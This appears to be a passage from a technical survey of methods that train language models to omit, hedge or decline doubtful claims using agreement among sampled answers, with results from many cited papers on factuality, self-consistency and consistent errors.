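Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of texts, one preferred and one rejected. It makes the preferred text more likely relative to the rejected one, and measures the change against a fixed copy of the model from before this training. The loss for one pair is

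L = −ln σ(β [ln(p(y₊)/p₀(y₊)) − ln(p(y₋)/p₀(y₋))])

where y₊ is the preferred text, y₋ is the rejected one, p is the probability under the model in training, p₀ is the probability under the fixed copy, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z). At the start, p equals p₀, so the bracket is zero and the loss is ln 2, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred text and halves that of the other, the bracket becomes ln 4. With β = 0.1, the loss falls to 0.63. A larger β means that a smaller change in the probabilities is enough to satisfy the loss, so the model stays closer to its starting point.

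DPO uses scores computed before training, so the model cannot game them as it can FiSCoRe's agreement reward. But each preference applies to a whole text. If the preferred biography contains a false claim, training makes that claim more likely along with the true ones. The model can learn which kinds of claim to avoid only from the pattern over many pairs. The ten biographies per person give 45 pairs, or up to 13,320 across the training set.

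The training texts contain no "I don't know". The model learns to leave out doubtful claims, and the reader cannot tell that anything is missing.

### Results with and without references

Tian and colleagues compared their method with a version that differed only in using FActScore, an automated fact-checker, to find the share of a text's claims that Wikipedia supports. The table shows the average numbers of correct and incorrect facts per text, in texts about people and medical conditions that were not in the training set.

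| Model and task | Ordinary fine-tuning | Reference-free | With references |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 7B, biographies | 13.78 / 12.16 | 10.59 / 2.94 | 14.81 / 3.75 |
| Llama 2 7B, biographies | 12.19 / 5.19 | 11.31 / 2.06 | 17.06 / 2.00 |
| Llama 1 7B, medical answers | 10.75 / 6.31 | 12.31 / 6.88 | 10.88 / 4.50 |
| Llama 2 7B, medical answers | 11.75 / 6.75 | 11.41 / 4.80 | 12.53 / 3.47 |

Both versions greatly reduced the errors in biographies. For Llama 2, they removed about the same number of incorrect facts, but the version with references also added nearly five correct ones, while the reference-free version lost about one. The reference-free version worked less well on medical questions, where Llama 1 made more incorrect statements after training than before, although the share of its facts that were correct rose from 63% to 64%.

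Only the Llama 1 results test whether a model can learn from its own agreement, because Tian and colleagues sampled the 20 answers from Llama 1 even when they were training Llama 2. If Llama 2 knew a fact that Llama 1 did not, the fact got a low score and Llama 2 learned to avoid claims like it.

The counts in the table also come from FActScore, so they may favour the version trained on FActScore's verdicts. Human raters confirmed a large improvement for that version, which raised the share of correct facts in Llama 1's biographies from 58% to 85%. They did not rate the reference-free version.

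### Does the model know more or say less?

Without references, the Llama models improved their biographies mostly by including fewer facts, and they dropped incorrect facts at a higher rate than correct ones. The average Llama 2 biography shrank from 17.4 facts to 13.4, a net loss of about three incorrect facts and one correct one. Removing four facts at random would have eliminated only 1.2 incorrect ones on average. For Llama 1, incorrect facts made up just under half of the original text but about three-quarters of the net reduction.

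Training can also bring out a better answer. In one example from Tian and colleagues, the model gave Mukesh Ambani's birthplace as Mumbai after ordinary fine-tuning and correctly as Aden, Yemen, after reference-free training. The example compares only one sample from each model, so the difference could be due to chance.

The version with references added correct facts about people who were not in the training set, so Llama 2 must already have known those facts. The reference-free version stated almost six fewer correct facts, probably because agreement scores penalise true claims that the model is unsure of. If 8 of 20 answers give the right year and the rest give various other years, the claim scores 0.4, whereas a check against Wikipedia would give it full credit.

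Reference-free training can also reduce incorrect facts without reducing the number of correct ones. When Tian and colleagues applied it to the chat version of Llama 2, correct facts per biography rose from 19.0 to 20.9 and incorrect ones fell from 6.4 to 4.8.

Both versions reward brevity, because a text's score is an average over its claims. A biography with a single claim that scores 1 beats one with 20 claims that each score 0.95. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, argue that rewarding only the accuracy of claims makes models too conservative. They sample eight answers from the base model, extract the claims, and build a checklist from those that Wikipedia supports. The reward then includes the fraction of the checklist that a new answer covers, so leaving out a known fact lowers the reward.

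A pilot study in *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) suggests that preference training cannot easily add knowledge. When Llama 2 7B wrote biographies, 39% of its facts were correct, and giving it retrieved documents raised the share to 55%. But after DPO trained the model to prefer the texts written with documents, only 24% of the facts it wrote without them were correct. Training it instead on its own unaided texts, ranked by FActScore, raised the share from 39% to 42%. Training on unfamiliar facts apparently teaches a model to guess, even when the facts are true.

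What a model learns from biographies may not carry over to other tasks. In *Beyond Under-Alignment*, Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained two Llama models on pairs of biographies ranked with FActScore. On other kinds of questions, performance either barely improved or fell, by up to 8.5%. They attribute this to ranking whole texts, which doesn't show the model which fact was wrong. To fix this, they asked the model several times whether a single fact was true and, if its answers conflicted, added a training pair with one right and one wrong answer. This improved performance by 3.45% on average, but choosing the right answer requires knowing whether the fact is true.

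### Leaving doubtful claims out

A reader who wants a reliable summary may accept less detail than one looking for leads. In *Factuality on Demand*, Gong, Chen and colleagues (2026) therefore trained Mistral 7B to follow a requested level of accuracy, such as 90% of facts correct. For each training biography, they asked the model whether each claim was true and ranked the claims by the probability it gave to "True". They then removed the lowest-ranked claims one at a time until the rest met the requested level, as measured by FActScore. The ranking uses the model's confidence without sampling, but the stopping point depends on references.

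The table shows how often the model's biographies met the requested level.

| Requested share of correct facts | No request, untrained | Request, untrained | Request, trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 15.9% | 14.8% | 18.7% |
| 90% | 5.5% | 3.8% | 12.6% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | 23.6% |

Training helped, but the model still missed the requested level at least three-quarters of the time. The levels also give users poor control. A biography with no errors meets the 80% level too, so a user who wanted 80% would have succeeded more often by asking for 100%, though the biography would probably have been less detailed.

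*Think Through Uncertainty* (Liu and Wang, 2026) trains a model to list claims with a stated confidence for each. A threshold then removes the doubtful claims before the model writes its final answer. The training labels came from retrieved evidence. In the last stage of training, each correct claim added 1 − ε to the reward and each incorrect one subtracted ε, with ε set to 0.6. Adding a claim therefore raises the expected reward only if the claim has more than a 60% chance of being right. Because the reward is a sum and not an average, the model gains nothing by dropping claims that are likely to be correct. For Llama 3.1 8B, the share of correct claims in biographies rose from 46% to 66%.

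Liu and Wang trained the stated confidence separately. When they rewarded accuracy and calibration together, about 95% of the confidence values rose above 0.9, whether or not the claims were correct.

Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* that removing claims from a finished answer can also damage it when its parts depend on each other. Their method multiplies the scores of an answer's claims and compares the product with a threshold to decide whether to keep or reject the whole answer. Ten claims that each score 0.95 have a product of 0.60. The method does not train the answering model. Another language model scores the claims, and the threshold comes from examples with known errors.

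### Hedging doubtful claims

Hedging keeps a doubtful claim but warns the reader about it. Prompting a model to hedge helps only a little. *MetaFaith* (2025) reports that models stated answers decisively even when their samples disagreed, and that even when a prompt asked for hedges, the strength of their wording was only weakly related to their confidence.

Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, trained models to hedge using labels from samples alone. They drew ten answers to each question. For each answer, they calculated the share of the other nine that did not contradict it, and chose a matching phrase. In the Canberra example, with clusters of 6, 3 and 1, the hedges would be:

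| Answer | Other answers that agree | Share | Hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 5 of 9 | 0.56 | "likely" |
| Sydney | 2 of 9 | 0.22 | "unlikely" |
| Melbourne | 0 of 9 | 0 | "impossible" |

Training on all ten hedged answers teaches the model to qualify its answers without changing how often it gives each one. This score compares the samples with the particular answer, which avoids the weakness in Tian and colleagues' version.

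Eikema and colleagues measured how well the wording of answers matched the agreement among samples, on a scale where 0.5 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. On trivia, training raised OLMo 2 13B's score from 0.52 to 0.78, while prompting it to hedge gave 0.58. Accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. A model can score well and still express certainty about a false answer, because if it repeats that answer ten times, it learns to call it "certain". The method can in principle hedge each claim in a long answer, but they trained and tested it on questions with short answers.

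Two related methods share this limitation. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) sorted questions into five confidence levels using ten samples per question, and trained on answers worded to match. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) drew 100 samples per question and used gold answers to correct each answer's share of the samples. If answers with a share of 0.9 were right only 70% of the time, the model would learn to add "high confidence" instead of "very high confidence". This correction addresses the overconfidence of instruction-trained models, but it requires gold answers, and the main tests used multiple-choice questions.

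In *LoGU*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) checked the claims in long answers against references. They had GPT-4o rewrite the contradicted claims as admissions of uncertainty, such as "I am not sure when she was born", and fine-tuned models on the revised texts. They then used DPO to discourage doubt about claims the references supported. In Llama 3 8B's biographies, incorrect claims fell from 20.4 to 4.8 per text, and the share of definite claims that were correct rose from 52% to 71%.

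These figures imply that the number of correct definite claims also fell, from roughly 22 to 12 per biography. Some of the model's doubt was unnecessary. When Yang and colleagues turned the uncertain claims into short questions, they found that only 71% of the admissions of uncertainty were both specific and about something the model could not answer correctly. Hedging single claims can therefore cause over-abstention, just as omitting them can.

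### Making doubtful claims vaguer

A model that has low confidence in the day of Earhart's birth can still give the year. Goren and colleagues have the model write a series of increasingly vague versions of each uncertain claim and state its confidence in each version. The method keeps the most specific version whose confidence is above a threshold and deletes the claim if there is none.

To measure how much information remains, they count how many entities fit a claim:

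I = 1 − ln(number that fit) / ln(number of that type)

Wikidata, a public database, lists about 12.4 million people, of whom 20,313 were born in London and 135,340 in England. "Born in London" therefore contains 0.39 units of information and "born in England" 0.28. Replacing "born in London" with "born in England" keeps about 70% of the information, whereas deleting the claim keeps none.

Goren and colleagues tested five models, including GPT-5.2. They calculated the average share of incorrect claims over a range of thresholds, from keeping most of the information to keeping little. Making doubtful claims vaguer lowered this average by 21% on biographies and 13% on questions about other subjects, compared with deleting them. The method doesn't use training or repeated sampling, so its success depends on the confidence the model states.

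### Where the labels come from

*UNCLE* (2025), a benchmark for uncertainty in long answers, notes that most work on training models to express uncertainty covers short answers. Most of the methods above do too, and only Tian and colleagues trained on long answers with labels from samples alone.

| Method | Treatment of doubtful claims | Source of labels or scores | Long answers |
|---|---|---|---|
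| Tian and colleagues, reference-free | Omits | Samples | Yes |
| Li and colleagues | Omits | Samples checked against references | Yes |
| Gong and colleagues | Omits | Model's true-or-false probability and references | Yes |
| Liu and Wang | Omits | References | Yes |
| Yang and colleagues | Admits doubt | References | Yes |
| Eikema and colleagues | Hedges | Samples | No |
| Hager and colleagues | States a confidence level | Samples corrected with gold answers | No |
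| Goren and colleagues | Makes vaguer | Stated confidence, no training | Yes |

A developer could use sampling to choose how specific a claim should be. Suppose 20 answers about Earhart's birth include 8 that give 24 July 1897 and 11 that give other days in 1897. The full date has a share of 0.4, but the year has a share of 0.95. With a cutoff of 0.8, the training text would say that she was born in 1897. Writing this text would require no references, although choosing a good cutoff probably would. None of these papers tests this approach.

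## Does agreement among reasoning chains show when a reasoning model should abstain?

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before answering. A developer can sample several of these chains and measure how often they reach the same final answer. Agreement predicts correctness moderately well, but it fails when the chains share a mistake and is an especially poor signal on problems with a missing premise. Researchers have rarely used it to train reasoning models to abstain.

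### Voting on final answers

In self-consistency, a majority vote introduced by Wang and colleagues, the developer takes the most common final answer among the chains. The idea is that a problem often has many valid solutions that lead to the same answer, while mistakes tend to lead to different ones. With PaLM, a 540-billion-parameter model from 2022, voting over 40 chains raised accuracy on grade-school mathematics from 56.5% to 74.4%.

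The vote counts only final answers because two long chains almost never match word for word, even if they reach the same answer. The probability that a model gives an answer is the total probability of all the chains that lead to it, and the answer's share of the vote estimates that total. Simple text matching is usually enough to compare numerical answers, so the developer doesn't need an entailment judge.

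Wang and colleagues give the example of Henry, who cycles 60 miles. He stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the question is how far he travelled between the stops. Suppose eight chains go as follows:

| Chain | Steps | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stops at miles 20 and 45; 45 − 20 | 25 |
| 2 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 3 | 60 − 20, ignoring the second stop | 40 |
| 4 | Stops at miles 20 and 45; 45 − 20 | 25 |
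| 5 | Stops at miles 15 and 40; 40 − 15 | 25 |
| 6 | 60 − 20, ignoring the second stop | 40 |
| 7 | 60 − 20 − 15 | 25 |
| 8 | 20 + 15 | 35 |

The answer 25 has a vote share of 5/8, or 0.625, and the entropy of the answers is 0.90 nats. With a cutoff of one half, the label is "answer". If the penalty for a wrong answer is twice the reward for a right one, the cutoff rises to two-thirds and the label becomes "abstain".

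### Do the intermediate steps add information?

Chains 1 and 5 both reach 25, but chain 5 swaps the two distances and so gets the locations of Henry's stops wrong. The swap doesn't change the gap between the stops. The label depends only on the final answer, so the error doesn't affect it. But if the developer used chain 5 as the target for an "answer" question, the model would train on faulty reasoning.

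Requiring the steps to agree would expose chain 5 but would also put valid solutions in different clusters. Chains 2 and 7 never work out where the stops were, so they share no intermediate result with chains 1 and 4. Grouping the eight chains by method gives clusters of 2, 2, 2, 1 and 1. The entropy rises to 1.56 and the largest share falls to 0.25, as they might if the model were guessing.

Judging the quality of the steps may be more useful than counting how many chains share them. *Enhancing LLM Metacognition via Cognitive Pairwise Training* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) trained models to decide which of two chains was more trustworthy. A much larger model judged each pair eight times using the reference answer, and the researchers kept pairs on which at least five judgments agreed. After further training on mathematics, their 14-billion-parameter model scored 2.2 points higher in mathematics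 and 5.6 points higher on abstention than one trained without the comparisons. This suggests that the steps contain useful information, but the method requires reference answers and does not measure agreement between a model's own steps.

### How reasoning differs from recall

Sampling reasoning chains takes much more compute than sampling short factual answers. For 2,000 training questions, sampling eight chains per question would take 64 million tokens if each chain has 4,000 tokens, while sampling ten ten-token answers per question would take 200,000.

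Voting across chains tends to remove slips, such as arithmetic errors, because they occur in only some chains. But a misconception, such as using the wrong formula, can affect most chains, in which case the wrong answer wins the vote. *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling* (2026) describes this difference with the vote margin, the probability of the right answer minus that of the most likely wrong one.

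Suppose a problem has two possible answers and each chain is right 65% of the time, a margin of 0.3. A majority vote is then right 83% of the time with nine chains and 94% with 25. If each chain is right only 35% of the time, the margin is −0.3, and the vote is right 17% of the time with nine chains and 6% with 25. The answers split about 65 to 35 in both cases, so the developer cannot tell them apart without a gold answer.

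Longer thinking can also make wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models that can answer with or without a chain of reasoning. Because the weights are the same in both modes, differences in training cannot explain the results. Althoubi drew eight answers per problem and calculated the chance that two wrong answers to the same problem match:

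C = Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

Here N is the number of wrong answers and n is the number that give a particular wrong answer. In the cycling example, the wrong answers are 40, 40 and 35, so C is 2/6, or 0.33. The table shows the averages for three sets of competition mathematics problems and two multiple-choice tests.

| Benchmark | 8B, no reasoning | 8B, reasoning | 32B, no reasoning | 32B, reasoning |
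|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

Reasoning made wrong answers more likely to match each other in all ten comparisons. Because the models got fewer problems wrong with reasoning, Althoubi also compared only the problems on which they made at least two errors both with and without it. The increase remained in all nine comparisons that had enough of these problems.

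Reasoning also made agreement a slightly worse detector of errors. For the 8-billion-parameter model, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.95 to 0.92 on MATH-500 and from 0.87 to 0.81 on the other benchmarks combined. The fall was similar for the larger model, though the differences on individual benchmarks were uncertain. However, the share of problems on which fewer than half the samples were right fell from 37% to 14%, so an abstention method has fewer errors to catch in a reasoning model.

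### How well the vote predicts correctness

Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, compared vote share with the confidence that models stated as a number. They tested three open reasoning models with 8 to 30 billion parameters on 17 tasks. The table gives the average AUROC for telling right answers from wrong ones. The combined score is the unweighted average of vote share and stated confidence.

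| Score | Mathematics | Other science and technical subjects | Humanities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence, one chain | 0.71 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Vote share, two chains | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Vote share, eight chains | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.71 |
| Combined, two chains | 0.84 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Combined, eight chains | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.77 |

Two chains with stated confidences predicted correctness better than the vote share of eight chains. A developer making agreement labels for a reasoning model could therefore get better labels from a quarter as many chains by also asking the model to state its confidence. Other signals may not help as much. Althoubi combined agreement with five signals other than numerical confidence, including token probabilities, chain length and the number of hedging words, and found no average gain on new benchmarks.

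The vote is much less reliable on hard multiple-choice questions. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 samples from the GPT-4.1 family, models without special training in reasoning. On GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions with four options, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's samples agreed in 77% of cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini, asking for step-by-step reasoning lowered the corresponding error rate from 39% to 28%. These figures are approximate because students on a university course ran the experiments with their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions.

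Small models did no better on the same questions. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (Bahuguna, 2026) sampled 64 chains per question from two older models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3 8B. Among the questions with the highest agreement, the most common answer was right 52.5% of the time for Qwen2.5-7B and 28.6% of the time for Llama 3 8B. The Llama result is barely above the 25% expected from guessing. A vote threshold chosen on school mathematics could therefore label many science questions "answer" when the model is wrong.

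Multiple-choice tests also limit how well any confidence score can do, because some right answers are lucky guesses. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of GPQA Diamond questions right. If it knew some answers and guessed the rest at random, it knew about 18% of all the answers, and about half of its right answers were lucky guesses. Althoubi calculated that, under that assumption, no score based on the model's own output could have an AUROC above 0.735. Agreement had an AUROC of 0.605, so part of its poor result comes from the test format.

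### Using answer entropy to decline questions

*When Models Hesitate* (Arana, Carandang and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the student research workshop of the Association for Computational Linguistics, tested the vote as a rule for abstaining. The researchers gave 130 prompts to each of two GPT-4o models and two Claude 4.5 models, for a total of 520 cases. The prompts were grade-school mathematics problems, multiple-choice questions and instructions with a checkable constraint, such as writing a sentence without digits. For each case, they sampled five answers at temperature 0.7 and calculated the entropy of the extracted answers.

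All five answers agreed in 421 cases, and the majority answer was wrong in 40 of these (9.5%). In the other 99 cases, it was wrong 61 times (61.6%). Declining every case with any disagreement would give 81% coverage and reduce the risk from 19.4% to 9.5%. It would also decline 38 of the 419 cases the models got right, an over-abstention rate of 9%.

With five samples, every entropy threshold up to 0.5 requires all five to agree, because the lowest entropy above zero is 0.50, from a 4–1 split. Arana and colleagues therefore report the same results for all these thresholds, which they suggest means the threshold needs little tuning. But at a threshold of 0.6, which also accepts 4–1 splits, coverage rose to 94% and accuracy fell from 90.5% to 84.2%.

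The entropy score detected errors much better on the constraint prompts (AUROC 0.96) than on mathematics (0.68) or multiple-choice questions (0.66). For the constraint prompts, however, the software recorded only whether each response met the constraint, so the "answers" being compared were already marked right or wrong, and the result is not really label-free.

A model can also respond to disagreement by reasoning step by step instead of abstaining. When Arana and colleagues asked the models to do this on only the 99 cases with disagreement, overall accuracy rose from 80.6% to 92.3%. The remaining errors (7.7%) correspond to 40 cases, the same as the number of unanimous errors, which this rule never sends back to the model.

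### Training on the vote

The closest example of training on agreement for reasoning models is *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs* (Zollo, Wang and Zemel, 2026), which samples only two chains per training question and records whether their final answers match. If the first chain in the cycling example answers 25, a second chain will match it about 62.5% of the time. A single match reveals little about the model's consistency on one question, but the average over many similar questions shows how consistent it is on them.

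They use these matches to train a probe that predicts, after one chain, whether another chain would agree. A second step adjusts the predictions so that, for example, answers with a score of 0.8 match about 80% of the time. A system can then answer or defer to a person after a single chain. In tests on nine reasoning models, the method considerably improved how well confidence matched accuracy. But the mathematical guarantee covers only agreement, and the language model itself does not learn to abstain.

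Other researchers have trained models to state a confidence based on the vote, with mixed results. *Efficient Test-Time Scaling via Self-Calibration* (2025) weights each vote by the model's estimated probability that the answer is correct. If these estimates average 0.9 for the five chains that answer 25 and 0.5 for the other three, the target confidence for 25 is 4.5/6, or 0.75, compared with 0.625 without weighting.

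*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) found that training a model on the plain vote share made its stated confidence less accurate than leaving it untrained. The average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.093 for the vote share but 0.432 for the trained model. The paper attributes this to the model inheriting its target's overconfidence. That alone cannot explain such a large increase, so the training procedure probably made the problem worse.

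Most training that uses votes aims to improve answers. For example, *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy* (2026) describes TTRL, which rewards a model for giving the majority answer, even if it is wrong. In *Tempo-Zero* (2026), which trains models to reason about video, the majority answer was wrong for 57% of question groups with a 4-billion-parameter model and 48% with an 8-billion-parameter one. For the smaller model, all eight answers were the same wrong option in 21% of groups.

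Some methods are meant to limit the damage. *RESTRAIN* (2025) gives less weight to questions with low agreement, and *JURY-RL* (2026) uses a proof checker to test the majority answer before rewarding it. Neither method uses questions with scattered answers to teach abstention, though they would be natural examples. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) rewards "I don't know" but relies on verified answers. Yue and Vance used the vote itself to train abstention, but only for factual questions.

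### Problems with a missing premise

Some problems have no answer because they leave out a necessary fact. *AbstentionOPSD* (Li and Gu, 2026) gives the example of a 36-minute payphone call that costs 20 cents a minute after the sixteenth minute. The problem does not give the rate for the first 16 minutes, so nobody can work out the total.

If seven of eight chains assume an initial rate of 25 cents, they all answer $8. The vote share is 0.875, and the label is "answer". The vote can reveal the missing rate only if the chains invent different rates. Extracting the answers can also hide the problem. If five chains point out that the rate is missing and three answer $8, software that looks only for numbers will find three answers that all agree. A developer should therefore count "cannot be solved" as an answer in the vote. As with ambiguous questions, the best training target would be a response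 that asks for the missing information.

Reasoning models often answer a question even when their chains identify what makes it unanswerable. Li and Gu tested Qwen3-4B on unanswerable questions. Its chains explicitly identified the problem in nearly four-fifths of them, but the model still gave an unsupported answer to 42.7% of those. Li and Gu attribute this to earlier training that rewarded final answers.

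Their method, AbstentionOPSD, does not use agreement. It trains the model to behave as it would if a prompt told it to abstain from unanswerable questions. A frozen copy of the model, the teacher, sees this instruction, and the model in training, the student, does not. The student writes 32 chains about the payphone problem in each of ten training steps. At each token, the loss compares the student's probabilities p with the teacher's probabilities q:

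L = (1/T) Σ_t Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v))

T is the length of the chain, and v runs over the possible next tokens. The loss is zero where the student and teacher assign the same probabilities. Suppose that at one point the student assigns probability 0.9 to inventing a rate and 0.1 to stopping, while the teacher assigns 0.4 and 0.6. That point adds 0.55 to the sum, and training raises the student's probability of stopping.

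Li and Gu tested three Qwen3 models on 744 new questions in mathematics, history and science. Each cell shows the percentage of answerable questions the model got right, followed by the percentage of unanswerable questions it declined.

| Model | Untrained | Untrained, with instruction | Trained on the payphone problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 84.7 / 53.5 | 82.6 / 69.6 | 83.8 / 64.1 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.6 / 47.0 | 90.3 / 74.8 | 87.1 / 86.1 |
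| Qwen3-8B | 92.1 / 47.8 | 90.0 / 78.7 | 89.1 / 85.9 |

For the two larger models, training on one problem worked better than the instruction, but it worked worse for the smallest. The larger models also lost about three points on answerable questions. The rate at which Qwen3-4B answered after identifying the gap fell from 42.7% to 4.5%.

Li and Gu call the training example unlabelled because the loss uses no gold answer and no mark that the problem is unanswerable. But they chose a problem they knew lacked a premise, and the benefit disappeared when they trained on a version with the missing sentence restored. The method also depends on the model already responding to the instruction, so it offers little help with factual errors that the model makes confidently.

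These results suggest that agreement labels should take into account the chains' comments on the question as well as their final answers. A developer could label a problem "abstain" if most chains identify a missing premise, even if they all end with the same number. Li and Gu did not test such labels.

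## What happens when the model is consistently wrong?

A consistent error is a wrong answer that a model gives in all or nearly all samples. Semantic entropy across those samples is at or near zero, so the agreement label is "answer" and the wrong answer becomes a training target. Agreement labels therefore cannot teach a model to decline these questions. Catching such errors requires information from outside the model's samples, such as a second model's answers or gold answers.

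### The lowest risk that agreement labels allow

Suppose a hypothetical model gets 400 of 1,000 questions wrong, and 120 of those wrong answers are consistent errors. If the labels work perfectly on all the other questions, the tuned model declines the remaining 280 it would get wrong and answers the 600 it gets right. It still gets 120 of its 720 answers wrong, a risk of 17%.

A stricter threshold can make this worse. If the samples disagree slightly on 100 of the 600 questions the model gets right, a model that declines every question with any disagreement loses those 100 right answers but still makes all 120 errors. The risk rises to 120 out of 620, or 19%.

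More samples do not help. If the model always gives the same wrong answer, a hundred samples look the same as ten. If it gives the wrong answer with probability 0.95 and one alternative with probability 0.05, ten samples will all match 60% of the time, and fifty samples only 8% of the time. But the true entropy is 0.20 nats, below the lowest threshold that Tjandra and colleagues tried, so estimating it more precisely still produces the label "answer".

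In Chejarla's results across eight open models and 6,000 questions, 23.6% of the default answers were wrong. Accepting an answer only when five samples agreed kept 72.5% of the questions (coverage), and 7.9% of the accepted answers were wrong (risk). With ten samples, coverage fell to 67.6% and risk to 6.3%. On about 43 of every 1,000 questions, all ten samples agreed on a wrong answer.

### Where consistent errors come from

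Some consistent errors come from the training text. If a misconception is common on the web, a model can learn it as a fact and repeat it across samples because it has no strong competing answer. Outdated facts have the same effect. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of a model that links a company to a chief executive from a previous decade.

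A model that doesn't know a fact can also answer from a strong association. In *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) studied this with 20,000 invented people, each with a name and six facts such as a birth city and an employer. They trained models of 100 million to 1 billion parameters on texts about some of these people, and varied the probability that a person's surname determined a fact. As this link grew stronger, methods that use token probabilities or hidden states became worse at detecting false answers.

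They also fine-tuned the models to reply "I don't know" to questions about people missing from the training texts. The stronger the link between surnames and facts, the less often the models declined questions about other unknown people, and larger models did no better. When the link is strong, a guess based on the surname is usually right, so answering is somewhat reasonable, but the guess is wrong for people who break the pattern.

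The same paper looked for this effect in GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3, using Wikipedia to measure how often the things named in a question and its answer appear in the same articles. The models' ten sampled answers agreed more when those things appeared together more often. This is weaker evidence, because right answers probably also tend to involve things that appear together. However, in two smaller open models, detectors did barely better than chance where the association was strongest.

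A change in instructions can make a model give wrong answers to questions it otherwise answers correctly. In *HACK*, Simhi and colleagues selected questions that a model answered correctly six times out of six, then asked them again with different instructions. Between 3% and 14% of the answers became wrong. For example, after an instruction to be truthful and accurate, Llama 3.1 8B changed its answer for Greenland's national animal from the polar bear to the Arctic fox.

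Depending on the model, dataset and measure of certainty, 9% to 43% of these errors counted as certain. An error counted as certain if the model's certainty was above the threshold that best separated right answers from wrong ones, so the samples did not all have to match. Even at the top of both ranges, certain errors would affect only about 6% of the questions the model could answer.

An earlier paper from the same group, *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues, 2025), found a similar range. It used two prompts with deliberate spelling mistakes, one in the voice of a child with a school project and one about two students, and 10% to 40% of the resulting errors were made with certainty. The paper also tested several uncertainty measures for deciding when to decline these questions, and the diversity of sampled answers missed more errors than token probability did.

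Instruction training appears to make models more certain of their errors. In *HACK*, about 20% of the base Mistral 7B's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a first-token probability of at least 0.9.

Finally, some apparent consistent errors are mistakes in the answer key. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) describes 160 multiple-choice questions that 37 models all got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 of the models chose the same option, and in six of those cases the key was wrong or more than one option was right. Such cases were rare, but when many models give the same answer and the key marks it wrong, a developer should check the key before treating the answer as an error.

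### How common are they?

Tan and colleagues counted a wrong default answer as a consistent error only if 15 further samples all had the same meaning as it. They drew the samples at temperature 0.5 and compared meanings with bidirectional entailment. The low temperature makes agreement more likely, so the same models would probably have fewer consistent errors at temperature 1.

In tests of nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters on science and trivia questions, larger models made far fewer inconsistent errors, but the number of consistent errors stayed level or rose slightly. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* reports similar evidence from two Gemma models, where the 27-billion-parameter model was at least as certain of its errors as the 9-billion-parameter one. All these models date from 2024, so the trend may not hold for the strongest current models.

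If the trend holds, agreement labels will catch a shrinking share of errors as models improve. Suppose a larger model reduces the 280 inconsistent errors in the invented example to 100 but still makes 120 consistent ones. Consistent errors rise from 30% to 55% of all errors. The model now gets 780 questions right instead of 600, but the lowest possible risk falls only from 17% to 13%.

Choosing a more consistent model does not solve the problem. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) compared models on medical questions, adjusting for differences in medical knowledge, and found that the more consistent models were more vulnerable to a set of known medical mistakes. Within a single model, consistency on a topic did not predict vulnerability on that topic.

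Zhang, Gondara and Novikova (2026), in *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong*, tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 on finance exam questions and calculations from financial tables. They changed each question in up to ten ways, such as paraphrasing it, translating it or reordering its options, rather than just sampling the same prompt repeatedly. For each kind of change, they made three variants and scored how closely the answers to the original and the variants agreed, from 0 to 1.

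Low consistency was a useful sign of error, but most wrong answers were highly consistent. Of 2,014 wrong answers, 1,213 (60%) had a consistency of at least 0.8, compared with 89.7% of all answers. Accepting only answers that met this threshold would reduce the error rate from 8.7% to 5.8%, and about a third of the rejected answers were wrong.

The proportion of errors in the high-consistency range varied by type of question: it was 48% on the lower-level exam for financial analysts and 83% on the calculations. One kind of change, negation, reverses a question's meaning and should change the answer, so high consistency on negated questions does not mean the same thing as high consistency on paraphrased ones.

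The 36% of questions that Asaria and colleagues describe as confidently wrong is not comparable. In their main comparison, the models tuned on their score answered at most about 7% of all questions wrongly (0.19 coverage × 0.385 risk, for Llama 3.2 1B), so it is unclear what operating point the 36% comes from. Their score is also the token probability of a single answer, so the 36% does not measure how often a model repeats the same error across samples.

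### Does training entrench the error?

The model already gives a consistent error almost every time, so training on it barely changes the answer. The effect on whether the model answers is probably more important. If the model's internal state differs between confident errors and confident right answers, these examples train it to respond the same way in both cases.

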